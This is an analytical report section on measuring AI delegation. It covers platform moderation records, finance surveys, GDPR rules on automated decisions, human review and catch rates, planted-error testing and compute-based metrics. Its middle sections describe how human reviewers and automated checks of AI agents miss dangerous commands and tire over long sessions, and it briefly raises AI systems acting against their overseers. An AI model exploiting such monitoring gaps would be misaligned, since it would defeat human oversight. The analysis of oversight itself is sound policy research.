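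The two sources differ even on the number of decisions. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two sources' counts of actions that platforms took on their own initiative in response to breaches of their terms and conditions. These actions make up most of the database, and the two counts should in principle be the same.

| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the summary report (millions) |
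|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

Two sources can give similar totals but very different shares of automated actions. For advertisements, YouTube gave 48.98 million actions in the database and 48.25 million in its report, a difference of less than 2%. But the automated proportion differed by 1.5 on a statistical scale that runs from 0 to about 3.14, which is as large as the gap between, for example, 54% and 100%. TikTok's counts differed by about 90 million, but its automated proportion was fairly similar in both sources, which gives some support to its 91% figure.

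Trujillo and colleagues attribute many of the contradictions to platforms' different interpretations of the same rules, especially of what makes moderation "solely", "partially" or "non-automated". They also suspect that some platforms prepare their database records and summary reports separately. They gave X their lowest possible score for its database records and one of their highest for its summary report, which suggests that independent teams may have produced them. The researchers recommend explicit definitions and automatic checks on each file before publication. These steps would remove many errors, but so far a common form has not reliably produced a common measure.

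### What moderation records leave out

Platforms must issue a statement when they restrict content but normally issue none when they leave it alone, so the database omits the most common outcome of moderation. Under a similar rule, the benefits office would count only refused claims. If AI granted all 50,000 of the claims it decided and people made every refusal, the office would report an automated share of 0%, even though AI had decided half of all claims.

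The omission also hides the mistakes that automated systems make by failing to act. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for its moderation of user content. Recall is the share of offending items that a system catches, so if the figure is right, the system caught fewer than two in every thousand. The items it missed would not appear in the database as anyone's decisions. Papaevangelou and Votta point out another gap, which is that platforms need not issue statements for content they remove on the orders of courts or public authorities.

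"Automated" is also broader than "made by AI". Papaevangelou and Votta note that platforms mostly find terrorist and copyrighted material by hash-matching, in which software compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Such older software counts as automation under the DSA. The same ambiguity would arise if the lender's software had used a fixed rule for decades to reject applicants under 18. A regulator who counted those rejections would be measuring the use of computers in general. To exclude them, the regulator would need a definition of AI that worked across thousands of different programs.

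### Comparing moderation records over time

Papaevangelou and Votta examined 439 million records from the same eight platforms, covering four months from September 2023. They concluded that platforms enforced the vast majority of moderation decisions automatically. The pooled share in late 2025 was 24% to 33%, which might suggest that automation had declined sharply.

A change in the mix of platforms could explain much of the difference. TikTok supplied 54% of the records in the earlier period and 27% in the later one. If TikTok had automated 91% of its decisions in both periods and the other platforms had automated none, the pooled share would have fallen from 49% to 24% without any platform changing its methods. Different definitions could account for some of the rest. Papaevangelou and Votta's charts show how platforms detected content, and a platform can detect a post automatically but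 leave the decision to a person.

A platform can also automate a high share of its decisions and still employ many human moderators. In the platforms' reports from 2023, TikTok had 5,827 human moderators, the most of the eight. That was one for every 21,000 or so users, compared with one for every 190,000 at Facebook, though the comparison is rough because platforms counted their moderators in different ways. Papaevangelou and Votta suggest that TikTok may use automation for most content and people for the more difficult cases. A count of decisions treats a post that takes a moderator an hour the same as one that software removes in a fraction of a second.

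The records have had problems for years. Papaevangelou and Votta found that X reported only manual moderation in the database while acknowledging automated tools in its own reports. In *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025) studied 1.58 billion records from March to October 2024 and found that the earlier transparency problems persisted. X, for instance, reported no delay between when content appeared and when it was moderated.

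Shahi and colleagues also show how a single event can affect a count. On 21 July 2024, YouTube's moderation decisions surged as it acted against a large batch of advertisements, many of them for what it called "other restricted businesses". The records do not show what kind of businesses these were or why the surge happened. YouTube made all of these decisions automatically, which was unusual for it, so the surge would have raised its automated share for the month. A regulator who saw only that share could easily mistake one clean-up of advertising for a lasting shift to automated decisions.

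### Counting applications and firms in UK finance

Financial regulators in the United Kingdom have tried an easier method, asking firms how they use AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how financial firms treat their customers. The survey's unit was the "use case", meaning an application of AI such as detecting fraud or answering customers' questions.

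Firms reported that 55% of their AI use cases involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the system could make a range of decisions but was designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of use cases were fully autonomous.

The 2% is a share of use cases, not of financial decisions. Suppose the invented lender has ten AI use cases. One decides 900,000 loan applications without review, and the other nine help staff with tasks such as drafting letters and searching files. The lender's fully autonomous share would be 10% by use case and 90% by decision. Use cases are also as easy to split as decisions. If the lender divided its letter-drafting tool into eleven separate tools for different departments, it would have twenty use cases, and the share by use case would fall to 5%.

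The Bank of England survey asked firms to rate the importance, or materiality, of their use cases. They rated 62% as low, 22% as medium and 16% as high. Firms could base the rating on figures such as the number of customers affected, and on how much the application mattered to business decisions and to the firm's solvency. The ratings make the count more useful, but each firm judged its own systems, so a "high" rating at a small insurer may describe far less potential harm than a "medium" rating at a large bank.

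Results from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) came out on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part and 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents. The figures on agents are counts of firms, and one firm can appear in several rows.

| How agents are used | Share of firms |
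|---|---|
| Supporting people's decisions | 80% |
| Carrying out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Acting on their own, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Starting and carrying out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Comparing the last row with the 2% from 2024 does not show whether full autonomy grew, because the earlier figure is a share of use cases and the later one is a share of firms, about two of the 105. A firm that gave one agent broad autonomy would count as much as a firm that gave it to a thousand, so autonomous activity could multiply within those two firms without changing the result. The regulators also cautioned that differences in respondents and survey scope limit comparisons between years.

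A count of organisations can still show which powers they are willing to delegate. According to DIGIT, 16% of respondents used agents for automated communication with customers, but no more than 9% used them, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. Such a count does not measure how much organisations delegate. The lender, the hospital and the benefits office all let AI decide some cases alone, so the count would be three out of three whatever share of cases AI decided at each.

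### "Solely automated" decisions in data protection law

A platform that reports automated moderation in the DSA database faces no special restrictions for doing so, but classifying a decision as automated under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can bring extra duties. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

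An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use health data.

A regulator could use the legal definition in Article 22 to count automated decisions. The article also gives organisations a reason to keep decisions out of that category. If a person takes part in a decision, it is no longer based "solely" on automated processing, and the organisation may hope to avoid the extra duties.

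Adding a person to each decision can take little work. Suppose the lender hires clerks to click "approve" on each of the AI's 900,000 decisions, and each click takes ten seconds. The work would take 2,500 hours a year, or about one and a half full-time jobs. The lender could then report an automated share of 0% instead of 90%, and the pooled share for the three organisations would drop from 76.2% to 6.9%. If the clerks never disagreed with the AI, every applicant would get the same answer as before.

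European data protection authorities state in their guidelines on Article 22 that an organisation cannot escape the rules by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The United Kingdom legislated a similar idea in 2025, defining a decision as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement.

The EU's Court of Justice also made the rules on automated decisions harder to avoid in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores predicting whether people would repay, and lenders used them to decide on loans. The agency could argue that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it.

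By that reasoning, some or all of the invented lender's 100,000 reviewed applications might also count as automated if the reviewers gave the AI's recommendations decisive weight. The lender's share would then lie between 90% and 100%. To find out where, a regulator would have to know how the reviewers used the recommendations. The lender's log would not show this, because it would record the same click whether a clerk had studied the application or approved it unread.

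## Counting how often people review what AI does

A reviewer's click is logged whether they studied the AI's work carefully or not at all, so a regulator that counts reviews also has to find out how many mistakes the reviewers stop.

The review rate is the share of AI outputs or actions that a person checks before they take effect. It is 10% at the lender, 80% at the hospital and 50% at the benefits office. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that reviewers stop, out of those they see. Effective review is the review rate multiplied by the catch rate. If the AI is wrong equally often in reviewed and unreviewed cases, effective review is also the share of all its mistakes that people stop.

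The catch rates below are invented, as is the assumption that the AI gets 2% of cases wrong at all three organisations.

| Organisation | Review rate | Catch rate | Effective review | Mistakes stopped in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 10% | 60% | 6% | 1,200 of 20,000 |
| Hospital | 80% | 10% | 8% | 320 of 4,000 |
| Benefits office | 50% | 40% | 20% | 400 of 2,000 |

The hospital has by far the highest review rate, but its effective review is only slightly above the lender's, which is the lowest of the three. Its radiologists look at four scans in five but miss nine in ten of the mistakes in those scans. Reviewing every scan would raise effective review only from 8% to 10%, while doubling the catch rate would raise it to 16%.

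Effective review is measured as a percentage, so it cannot be added up across organisations. A regulator could convert it into a count by multiplying each organisation's number of decisions by the share that lacks effective review. That gives 940,000 for the lender, 184,000 for the hospital and 80,000 for the benefits office, or 1,204,000 in total. But this count has every problem of counting decisions, including that an organisation can easily split one decision into three.

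The calculation also depends on where the mistakes are. Suppose the lender's software sends clerks the most doubtful tenth of applications, and half of all the mistakes are in that tenth. The clerks would then stop 60% of those, or 30% of all mistakes, and the 6% in the table would be far too low. To find out where the mistakes are, an auditor would have to re-examine a sample of the decisions that nobody reviewed.

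A catch rate can also mislead on its own, because a clerk who rejected every application would catch 100% of the bad loans. It therefore needs to be reported with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly stops.

### What an AI company can see of human review

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often humans are involved in what AI agents do in real use. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built on its Claude models. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Anthropic had Claude classify each call from its context, including the surrounding instructions and conversation. By this method, 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

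The 73% measures human involvement, which is looser than review because a person can be involved in a task without checking each action before it takes effect. The figure is also probably too high. When Anthropic's researchers checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement when there was none. The two percentages also don't show how often people oversee the actions that matter most. About 8,000 of the sampled calls were irreversible, and people could have been involved in all of them or none.

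People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

Anthropic could follow experienced users more closely in Claude Code, its own coding agent, where it sees whole sessions. By default, the product asked users to approve each action, but they could turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks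 a question or gets interrupted.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. If so, a strict review rate would understate oversight, because a session on auto-approval would count as unreviewed even if its user watched closely and stopped the agent three times. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may instead be taking on harder tasks that need more correction. The number of interruptions also doesn't measure how many harmful actions users caught, because the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another was that Claude was slow or had hung. Harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing from the count too.

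A provider's data has other gaps. Outside its own products, Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests into one job, and it cannot tell whether a trade that an agent orders is real or part of a test. It also cannot see what customers do with the output. If the invented lender ran its loan system on Claude, Anthropic might see the request to assess an application but not the clerk who reads the recommendation later in the lender's software. Human involvement could therefore be higher than 73%, even though the classification errors inflate the estimate. The sample also gives more weight to jobs with many steps, since an agent that edits a file 40 times appears 40 times. Anthropic has no data on agents that run on other companies' models.

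Inside AI companies, review rates can be far lower. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) derives some from the companies' voluntary reports. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of them. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review 0.0001% or less. At OpenAI, the reports imply that 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding runs went to further review. These figures measure something different from the 73%, because a transcript records what an agent has already done, so reading one is closer to an audit than to approving an action in advance.

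### How many dangerous actions reviewers stop

Anthropic published a catch rate in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts in Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts. An approval rate that high can be consistent with careful review. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to object when a decision seemed worth their attention.

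To measure what people missed, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did no worse in longer sessions.

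The testers would have added little to the automated check. They stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Those six are 5% of the missed commands, well below the testers' overall rate of 13.6%. If the testers and the check had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Instead, they tended to miss the same commands as the check, which made them less useful as a second reviewer.

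Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because it was defending a change to its own product and a coding agent is more useful to customers if it can run for hours without stopping to ask. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by clicking "approve". They knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic does not report false-alarm rates for the experiment.

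Other research makes the decline more believable. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate moved by at least five percentage points, 65% became more lenient and 35% stricter. The reviewers' comments suggested habit more than a sensible response to agents that had proved reliable. The study recommends rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person.

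Catch rates also depend on what reviewers see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies, which found that people missed small but important errors when they checked an agent's work using a long list of its steps. Displays that focused on the steps gave useful context but could also give people reason to trust the agent too much.

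If reviewers tire, a higher review rate can make an organisation less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention falls with each request, and finds that safety is greatest when the system sends the reviewer only some of its actions. This result comes from a model rather than a study of human reviewers, but the invented hospital shows how it could happen. If its radiologists reviewed 20% of scans instead of 80%, and the extra time raised their catch rate from 10% to 50%, effective review would rise from 8% to 10%, but a regulator who looked only at the review rate would think oversight had fallen.

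### Planted errors and the example of airport screening

Airports have long used planted errors to measure catch rates in everyday work. Their X-ray systems project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto the scans of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether it was planted. The system records each hit or miss. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose score falls below a threshold.

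In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores are reliable and valid, using about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. On average, 2.9% of bags had a planted image.

Chance was the first problem, because some screeners get easier images than others. Reliability is the proportion of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, as long as the images were not too easy. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for an individual. A standard formula predicts how reliability grows with more images:

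new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the current reliability and *k* is how many times longer the test becomes. Doubling the test from 100 images to 200 gives a reliability of (2 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.7), or 0.82. If the hospital had 20 radiologists and a similar test worked as well there, it would need 4,000 planted scans, or 2.5% of the 160,000 they review. A regulator who wanted only the hospital's overall catch rate would need far fewer. With 400 planted scans, a measured rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

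The researchers also compared the scores with covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests, and those who scored higher on planted images were more likely to find it. But screeners scored higher on planted images than in the covert tests. Some planted images look artificial, and others may become familiar. Planted errors are therefore better for ranking reviewers, or following them over time, than for estimating how many real threats they catch. The airport's data also lacked a usable false-alarm rate.

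Planting errors also changes the work it measures. People tend to miss things they rarely encounter, and planted images make threats less rare and give screeners regular feedback. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, EU rules let screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a stretch to limit fatigue, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that time. A comparable limit for AI reviewers might be a maximum number of approvals an hour.

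Similar tests are now recommended for AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests putting known-bad outputs into the stream that reviewers approve. It also suggests reusing past cases after someone has worked out the right answer with enough time and resources. Comparing that answer with what reviewers catch under their normal workload indicates what the oversight is missing. For financial firms, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting proposals with material errors and blocking them before they can take effect. If approvals turn out to be a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy states.

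Such tests would be easier to run where the right response is clear, as when the benefits office plants a claim with a missing document. Many loan decisions have no agreed correct answer, so the lender would have to plant obvious mistakes and would probably overestimate its catch rate. Comparisons between sectors would also be weak, because some planted errors are harder to spot than others. Catching 10% of faint tumours may take more skill than catching 40% of missing documents. Organisations could also choose easy errors to plant, so a regulator would need to select the errors or plant them itself, as airport auditors do.

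A comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* also points out that planted errors mostly test for failures somebody expected and miss institutional ones. For example, a reviewer may spot a problem but work for an organisation that responds slowly, or that prefers not to respond because of its legal liability.

### Whether less human review means more exposure

Suppose the lender replaced all human review with an automated check on its million decisions. If the check caught 89% of mistakes, as Anthropic's did with dangerous commands, 2,200 of the 20,000 mistakes would get through, compared with 18,800 now. A regulator who measured safety by the human review rate would see it fall from 10% to zero and conclude that exposure had risen, although the number of mistakes that got through had fallen by 88%.

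For exposure to error, the case against insisting on human review is strong. Anthropic argued in its February study that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor and intervene. The August experiment supports the first part of that argument, at least for repetitive prompts. In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval do not lead to safe behaviour, but notes that the automated check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

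Exposure to loss of control, by contrast, concerns what happens if the AI systems fail in a way nobody planned for, or start to act against the wishes of the people responsible for them. A catch rate from planted errors is a poor measure of this exposure, because it covers only the errors the testers thought of. The lender's automated check might also share a flaw with the system it checks. If both treated a genuine type of payslip as a forgery, the lender could refuse thousands of honest applicants without an alert. Clerks who still read applications might notice the pattern. An automated check is also a form of delegation, because the lender hands over the checking as well as the decisions.

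*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents as they run. Nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take, thorough testing costs more than most organisations can afford, and reviewing only the finished output misses errors. These reasons support closer supervision than a series of "approve" buttons provides.

The argument from control depends on reviewers paying attention. The hospital's radiologists, who miss nine in ten mistakes, might also miss a change in the AI's behaviour. Replacing them with a better check would reduce exposure to error with little loss of real control, though the hospital would lose people who know the work and have the authority to object.

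Organisations can also combine automated checks with human review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes using automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions and people for irreversible, novel or high-impact ones. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. The lender could check every application automatically and have its clerks study the 20,000 largest or most unusual. Its human review rate would be 2%, but those reviews might be more useful than the 100,000 it does now.

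Less human review therefore does not necessarily increase exposure to error, but it does increase exposure to loss of control where reviewers were examining the AI's work before approving it. A regulator would need to record the share of mistakes stopped by any check, human or automated, separately from the share stopped by people. If the two were combined into one score, an organisation could offset the loss of its last attentive reviewer with a slightly better automated check.

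### Legal duties of human oversight

The EU's AI Act and UK data protection law both require something like effective review, but neither sets a minimum review rate or catch rate.

The AI Act applies the duty to "high-risk" systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The article's closest thing to a count is its rule that at least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

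None of this applies yet. The duty was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review gives credit assessment as an example of the first group and medical devices as an example of the second, so the lender would probably have to comply before the hospital.

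Enforcement may be difficult even then. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider could warn the hospital's radiologists about over-reliance, and the hospital could still give them too many scans to read carefully.

The UK's legal test of "meaningful human involvement" took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026). *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, states that the reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system and consider the relevant information. These conditions apply to every decision and occasional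 spot checks are not enough, so the lender could not use its 100,000 reviews to show human involvement in the other 900,000.

The ICO has also found reviews that involved little scrutiny. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes employers who believed that recruitment software only supported their managers' decisions. In one case study, the software rated candidates red, amber or green. Managers were trained to review every score, but they concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classed those rejections as solely automated, although a review rate based on clicks would have been 100%.

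The ICO published the draft guidance for consultation in March 2026. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

Under the draft, organisations should record how a person took part in each decision, which would give auditors more information than a log of clicks. Planting errors could also help show whether reviewers were paying attention. But a low catch rate would not settle the legal question, because a radiologist can study a scan carefully, have full authority to overrule the AI and still miss a faint tumour.

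## Measuring delegation by computing power

An AI system uses computing power for every piece of work it does, whether or not a person reviews the result. If the hospital's AI reads more scans, the hospital's bill from the AI provider usually rises, and a data centre usually uses more electricity. A regulator could therefore try to measure delegation by how much computing power AI systems use.

### Training, inference and tokens

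Computing power, or compute, is measured in floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the number of operations it takes to build a model. To build it, the developer runs vast amounts of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Inference compute is the number of operations it takes to run the finished model.

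Tokens are the pieces of text, often a short word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes. Many models also turn images into tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from a research group that tracks the growth of AI, explains how tokens relate to operations. For every token, the model does one multiplication and one addition with each of its active parameters, the ones it uses for that token:

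operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has about a trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion per token, so each token takes about 64 billion operations. Relating each token to the preceding text takes additional operations, and their number grows with the length of that text.

### The case for compute

Compute used by the lender and the hospital can be added together because their operations are the same kind of event, and the same chip could perform both.

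Computing power is also physical, and the electricity that large developers' chips need is hard to hide. OpenAI's disclosed capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses such figures to estimate how much compute the largest developers have. Providers commonly charge by the token, so many of the usage records exist before any regulator asks for them. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator could therefore cover most of the world's supply by dealing with them.

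But those companies would know less than a regulator needs. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, so the owner of a chip can record how long it ran without knowing whether it was assessing loans or training a new model. Only inference can carry out work that customers have delegated, and Epoch AI estimates that inference used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. The rest went to research and training, with a larger share for research the year before. A measure of delegation based on all the electricity used would therefore be far too high.

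Outsiders' estimates are also rough. Epoch AI converts different chips into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100, and estimates that Google DeepMind was using between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no independent technical mechanism for verifying the figures that developers report to regulators.

### Legal thresholds on training compute

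Some laws already regulate AI developers according to the computing power used to train their models. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and includes later rounds of training in the total. Developers above this threshold must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and those that also exceed a revenue threshold have further duties.

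These thresholds sort models by what they can probably do, not by how much anyone delegates to them. A model's training compute is the same whether it is used to decide no loans or 900,000. The hypothetical lender could delegate 90% of its decisions to a model far below the threshold. A developer could also train a model above the threshold and never release it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none ties an obligation to inference.

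Training compute has become less reliable even as a guide to capability. A developer can make a smaller model more capable by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* illustrates this with a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations when the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ when it uses more inference. People who want a hard limit on training compute also disagree about where to set it. Of the eight proposals for international agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), four would ban training above a set amount of compute, with ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

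### The three organisations measured in tokens

A measure of delegation would have to count inference. Suppose the lender's AI processes 2,000 tokens per application, the hospital's 50,000 per scan and the benefits office's 20,000 per claim. All decisions count, including those a person reviews.

| Organisation | Decisions a year | Tokens per decision | Tokens a year | Share of all tokens | Share of decisions made by AI alone |
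|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2 billion | 14% | 90% |
| Hospital | 200,000 | 50,000 | 10 billion | 71% | 20% |
| Benefits office | 100,000 | 20,000 | 2 billion | 14% | 50% |
| All three | 1,300,000 | | 14 billion | 100% | 76% |

The hospital delegates the smallest share of its decisions but accounts for 71% of the tokens, because a scan takes more processing than a loan application. Leaving out the reviewed cases would narrow the gap, but the hospital would still rank first, with 2 billion of 4.8 billion tokens (42%) to the lender's 38%. Token counts alone would not show which cases to leave out, because a scan uses the same number of tokens whether or not a radiologist looks at it afterwards.

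If all three used a model like Kimi K2.6, their 14 billion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's current legal threshold for training, even though the total includes a year of decisions about a million loans and 200,000 scans.

Token counts can also fall without any reduction in delegation. If a new model used a tenth of the tokens for the same work, the total would drop to 1.4 billion and measured exposure would fall by 90%, even though AI would still make 990,000 decisions alone.

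Compute can also rise while exposure to error falls. Suppose the lender doubled its token count by adding an automated check that used another 2,000 tokens per application and stopped 89% of the AI's mistakes. A limit on compute would discourage the lender from adding that check, and would reward it for switching to a model that used less compute but made more mistakes.

### Tokens, operations and real use

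Token counts and operation counts can move in opposite directions. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total* cites a finding that one of them, Gemini Flash 2.5, used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor. Some developers have also reduced the number of operations per token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which cuts the compute per token about 18-fold.

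If the lender adopted both changes at once, its token count would rise from 2 billion to 34 billion, but its operations would fall by about 6%. The regulator would therefore record either a large increase in the lender's exposure or a slight decrease, depending on which unit it used.

The hardware needed per token also depends on the length of the request. Epoch AI modelled how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce with Kimi K2.6. With 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, the chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second, but only 500 million with 128,000 input tokens for the same output. Counting input as well as output, the totals are 180 billion and about 65 billion tokens a second, so a token in the longer request requires nearly three times as much hardware.

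These problems make the published totals hard to interpret. In *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026), who runs Google, called tokens a great "proxy" for how widely people are adopting AI. He said Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, roughly 480 trillion a year later and more than 3.2 quadrillion by May 2026. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that traffic from other companies' software that uses Google's models reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute that October, up 40% in three months. For all providers together, Epoch AI cites an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, growing about tenfold a year.

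The Decoder has argued that Google's token totals mostly reflect computing effort, not real usage. The figures for summer 2025 support this, since Google's monthly total more than doubled between May and June, and its users are unlikely to have doubled the work they gave AI in a month. Over longer periods, the criticism goes too far. In the year to May 2026, Google's token total grew about sevenfold, and daily requests to its Gemini app grew more than sevenfold. The app is only one of Google's products, so the similar growth may be partly coincidence, but real usage clearly grew a lot.

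### How fast a fixed cap would lose its meaning

A cap on compute would limit delegation only as long as a given task took roughly the same number of operations. That number has been falling quickly.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used prices to estimate the decline. On tests of science, mathematics and software engineering, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time. Among the best-value models, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025.

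Some of that came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, which do not change how many operations a task takes. To remove the effect of margins, the researchers looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition should keep prices close to costs. They then divided out the falling price of hardware, which left a factor of about 3 a year. On the science questions it was 3.22 (90% confidence interval 1.54 to 6.75). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats inference efficiency as the ideal measure of such progress, and gives this estimate half the weight in an average of four estimates.

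If the yearly gain is *g*, a fixed cap allows *g*ᵗ times as much work after *t* years.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Work under the cap doubles in | Work under the cap reaches ten times in | Work allowed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 (low end) | 19 months | 5.3 years | 4 times |
| 3.22 (central estimate) | 7 months | 2 years | 33 times |
| 6.75 (high end) | 4 months | 1.2 years | 308 times |

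On the central estimate, a cap that just covered the three organisations' 1.3 million decisions today would allow more than 13 million two years later. A cap on the number of chips would also loosen over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as before.

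The central estimate applies to buyers who keep switching to the best-value model. An organisation that kept its old model would see no gain. When Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation for the science questions with every downloadable model included, they found no clear gain. The gains also depended on difficulty. Before any adjustment for hardware, the price of reaching the highest range of scores on the science test fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest.

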